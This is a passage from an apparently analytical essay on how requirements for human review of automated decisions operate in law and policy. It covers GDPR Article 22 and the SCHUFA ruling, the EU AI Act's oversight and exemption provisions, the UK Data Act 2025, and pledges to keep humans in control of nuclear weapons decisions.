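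A human check can therefore make automation lawful in two ways. Article 22 doesn't apply if a person takes a real part in the decision. If nobody does, two of the article's exceptions can still allow the decision, provided the organisation promises human intervention afterwards.

Article 22 restricts what a bank may do, because without it the bank could automate all its lending decisions, subject to the rest of the law. But the bank can easily comply by putting a clerk at the end of the process, and the article doesn't require the clerk to improve the decisions. This would be overcompensation if lawmakers had otherwise been ready to restrict the scoring itself, though the text of the article can't show whether they were.

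The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this way of complying in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives lenders scores for how likely people are to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

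The Court ruled against SCHUFA, holding that a score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to start, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's observation that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision-making under the GDPR* notes that the Court saw a risk that companies would get round Article 22 if it treated the score as mere preparation. The Court also read the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. As The National Law Review explains, the Court left it to the German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

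The ruling makes it harder to gain permission by adding a nominal reviewer. The Court looked at how much the score influenced the lender, and did not treat the lender's formal power to disagree as decisive. That is an improvement by Green's standards, but the Court tested whether the human has any influence without asking, as Green does, whether that influence does any good. A bank could reduce its reliance on scores by telling staff to overrule them more often, and on the experimental evidence that could easily make its decisions worse.

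Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people, with tighter limits for sensitive data, as long as people can obtain human intervention afterwards. The Act is a better example than the GDPR of a human check widening what is permitted, because British law used to prohibit automating many of these decisions and now allows it with a human safeguard. But British companies already had to offer human intervention under two of the old exceptions, so Parliament was extending a familiar safeguard to more decisions. The government also wanted to make automation easier for its own sake. Showing overcompensation would require evidence that Parliament would have refused to allow this automation without the safeguard.

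### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves, imposing duties on AI that it classes as high-risk, including many systems for hiring, credit and policing. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. Walter complained that the draft Act ignored human error in supervision. The reference to automation bias partly addresses this, but a provider can warn people about the bias without showing that they overcome it.

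Employers could buy hiring software before the Act existed, and Article 14 does not lift any earlier ban on it. The article mostly governs uses that were already allowed. By delaying the Act's high-risk duties, the EU has also unintentionally provided a rough test of whether its permission depends on the human overseer. The duties were due to apply to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, from 2 August 2026. A set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, postponed most of them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. CMS, a law firm, attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

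Lawmakers let these uses continue when they postponed the human oversight, which suggests that they had not allowed the uses only because a person would oversee them. This is only moderate evidence, since they expected the delay to be temporary and the GDPR still applied.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This makes stacked review a legal requirement, and the word "separately" suggests that lawmakers wanted the checks to be independent. Two people who compare the same blurred photograph with the same suggested match may still make the same mistake. EU or national law can drop the requirement for police, border and asylum work where it considers two checks disproportionate, and the use then remains lawful without the second reviewer.

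One part of the Act does make human judgement the difference between a banned use and an allowed one. Article 5 bans AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It exempts AI that supports a human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. Lawmakers therefore relied on those facts as well as on the human reviewer.

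Article 6(3), by contrast, takes some systems used in a listed area out of the high-risk class, provided they pose no significant risk. A system can qualify if it does a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. Several of these conditions assume that a person does the important part of the work.

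The exemption therefore lets providers do more without meeting the high-risk duties, including the Article 14 duty to design a system so that people can oversee it effectively. That duty doesn't apply when a system is exempt because a person makes the real assessment. If that person in practice follows whatever the system has prepared, the exemption depends on a human check that nobody was required to test.

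This is the same risk that the Court saw in the SCHUFA case, where the agency had described its score as preparation for someone else's decision. The Act limits it by keeping any listed system that profiles individuals in the high-risk class, so a credit score like SCHUFA's could not be exempted. It also requires the provider to document why a system is exempt. Much will depend on how strictly regulators read the conditions for exemption. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on classification under Article 6. Since Article 6(3) decides only who has to meet the high-risk duties, it will have little practical effect until those duties apply. Article 6(3) fits Sagan's mechanism better than any other provision of the Act, because trust in human judgement is part of the reason for the lighter treatment. Nobody yet knows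 whether providers will use it to put riskier systems on the market.

### Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons

Several nuclear states have promised that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. Britain also promised in its defence AI strategy to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control, however it used AI in its strategic systems.

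China joined the United States in a narrower statement on 16 November 2024. Biden and Xi agreed that people must stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan, in remarks published by The American Presidency Project, said it was the first time the two countries had stated this. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reported that China's official summary included the same point, but that it was unclear whether talks would follow.

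The American pledge of 2022 is broader than the statement with China, which mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge also covers actions that inform the president, which could include judging whether a warning is real.

Nuclear states have been less willing to accept broader commitments. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The United Nations records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore. Even this resolution assumes that states may put AI into these systems. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on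 Military Use of AI* reports that the resolution also encouraged states to study the dangers together.

In February 2026 the United States and China also declined to join 35 countries in a non-binding declaration on military AI that affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons. UNN's *US and China refuse joint declaration on military AI use*, citing Reuters, reports that some participants were uneasy about endorsing more specific policies than at earlier summits.

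The two countries' positions moved closer in November 2026, when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed AI should not be autonomous for major military actions. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026) gives a fuller wording, in which people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". On that wording, AI could make military decisions as long as a person was involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how much involvement would be enough, or how anyone would check.

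Russia has not publicly joined the US–China understanding on nuclear weapons. Before the Shenzhen meetings, Diário de Notícias' *China, EUA e Rússia negoceiam acordo sobre uso de IA*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the three countries were discussing a commitment to human control. Their leaders then issued a declaration that promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but sets no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration's other subjects are UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials.

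### AI in warning and planning

American commanders have said openly that they want AI for the work that precedes a decision. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), its director, Daryl Kimball, quotes two heads of US nuclear forces. One said in October 2024 that advanced AI would "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". His successor said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, helping to analyse vast streams of data.

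Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches. AI could improve how these systems process and verify the information and present it to people. If so, it might lower the risk of a false alarm, and a command that adopted AI for this reason would not be overcompensating.

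In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp also caution against assuming that nuclear AI is advancing quickly. They say it is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran. Experience with AI in conventional targeting could still influence how officers plan for nuclear targets.

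Kimball worries that speed will weaken human oversight of the plans as well as the final decision. A president in a crisis chooses among options that others have prepared, so a machine that helps select them can affect the outcome without making the choice. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams makes a similar point about warnings. She writes that if AI shortens decision time until people need AI to keep up, it is unclear what meaningful human control would be.

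To catch a false alarm, a reviewer needs independent grounds for doubting it. In the standard example, from September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false. A real attack seemed unlikely to begin with so few, and ground radar had not confirmed the warning. An officer who saw only an AI's combined assessment of the satellite and radar data would have had less reason to doubt it. The same error could then mislead both the AI and the officer checking it, which would be a common-mode failure.

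### Does the pledge make wider use look safe?

Among analysts, the claim closest to Green's appears in The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*. It argues that constant reassurance that humans are in the loop has drawn attention away from "left of launch" operations, in which a military tries to predict an enemy's launch and disable the weapons first. Williams also thinks the debate about human control is too narrow, because AI is already entering intelligence, cyber operations and targeting.

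Neither The New Republic nor Williams shows that the pledge caused any of this. The New Republic says AI is spreading because commanders find it irresistible after its performance in Iran. Williams says governments have a limited understanding of the risks, which would be a problem with or without a pledge.

Others think the pledge is useful but limited. Scharre and Depp had recommended China's agreement and call it "a valuable first step". In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former American officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire treat it as only a starting point, and discuss how AI is beginning to be used in early warning. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) recommends that governments turn the principle into "operational safeguards".

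The pledge would most restrain a government that was tempted to automate a launch. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, to make sure it could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders, and Russia inherited it. The United States and China had no known plans to hand the decision to a machine, so they gave up little when they promised not to. The promise may become more valuable if faster weapons make automation more tempting.

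For the same reason, it is hard to show that trust in the human decision-maker led anyone to permit more AI in warning or planning. The American commander praised AI in October 2024, before the statement with China, so it can't explain his view. The American pledge of 2022 came early enough that it could have influenced him, but commanders also had other reasons to want AI, since they had more data than people could read and their rivals were adopting it.

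The pledges make wider use of AI easier to defend, and Britain's wording explicitly allows it. In the 1958 briefing on sealed-pit bombs, the colonels went further and used the safer design to argue for flights that the Air Force had avoided. A comparable document about AI would show a command refusing to rely on an AI warning system until someone pointed out that an officer would check it.

Williams proposes independent fail-safe reviews, in which a government periodically examines its nuclear systems for ways they might lead to accidental or unauthorised use. Reviewers could ask whether an AI tool would be acceptable without the officer who checks it. If not, they could test that officer with false warnings, including some that the AI wrongly identifies as real with high confidence.
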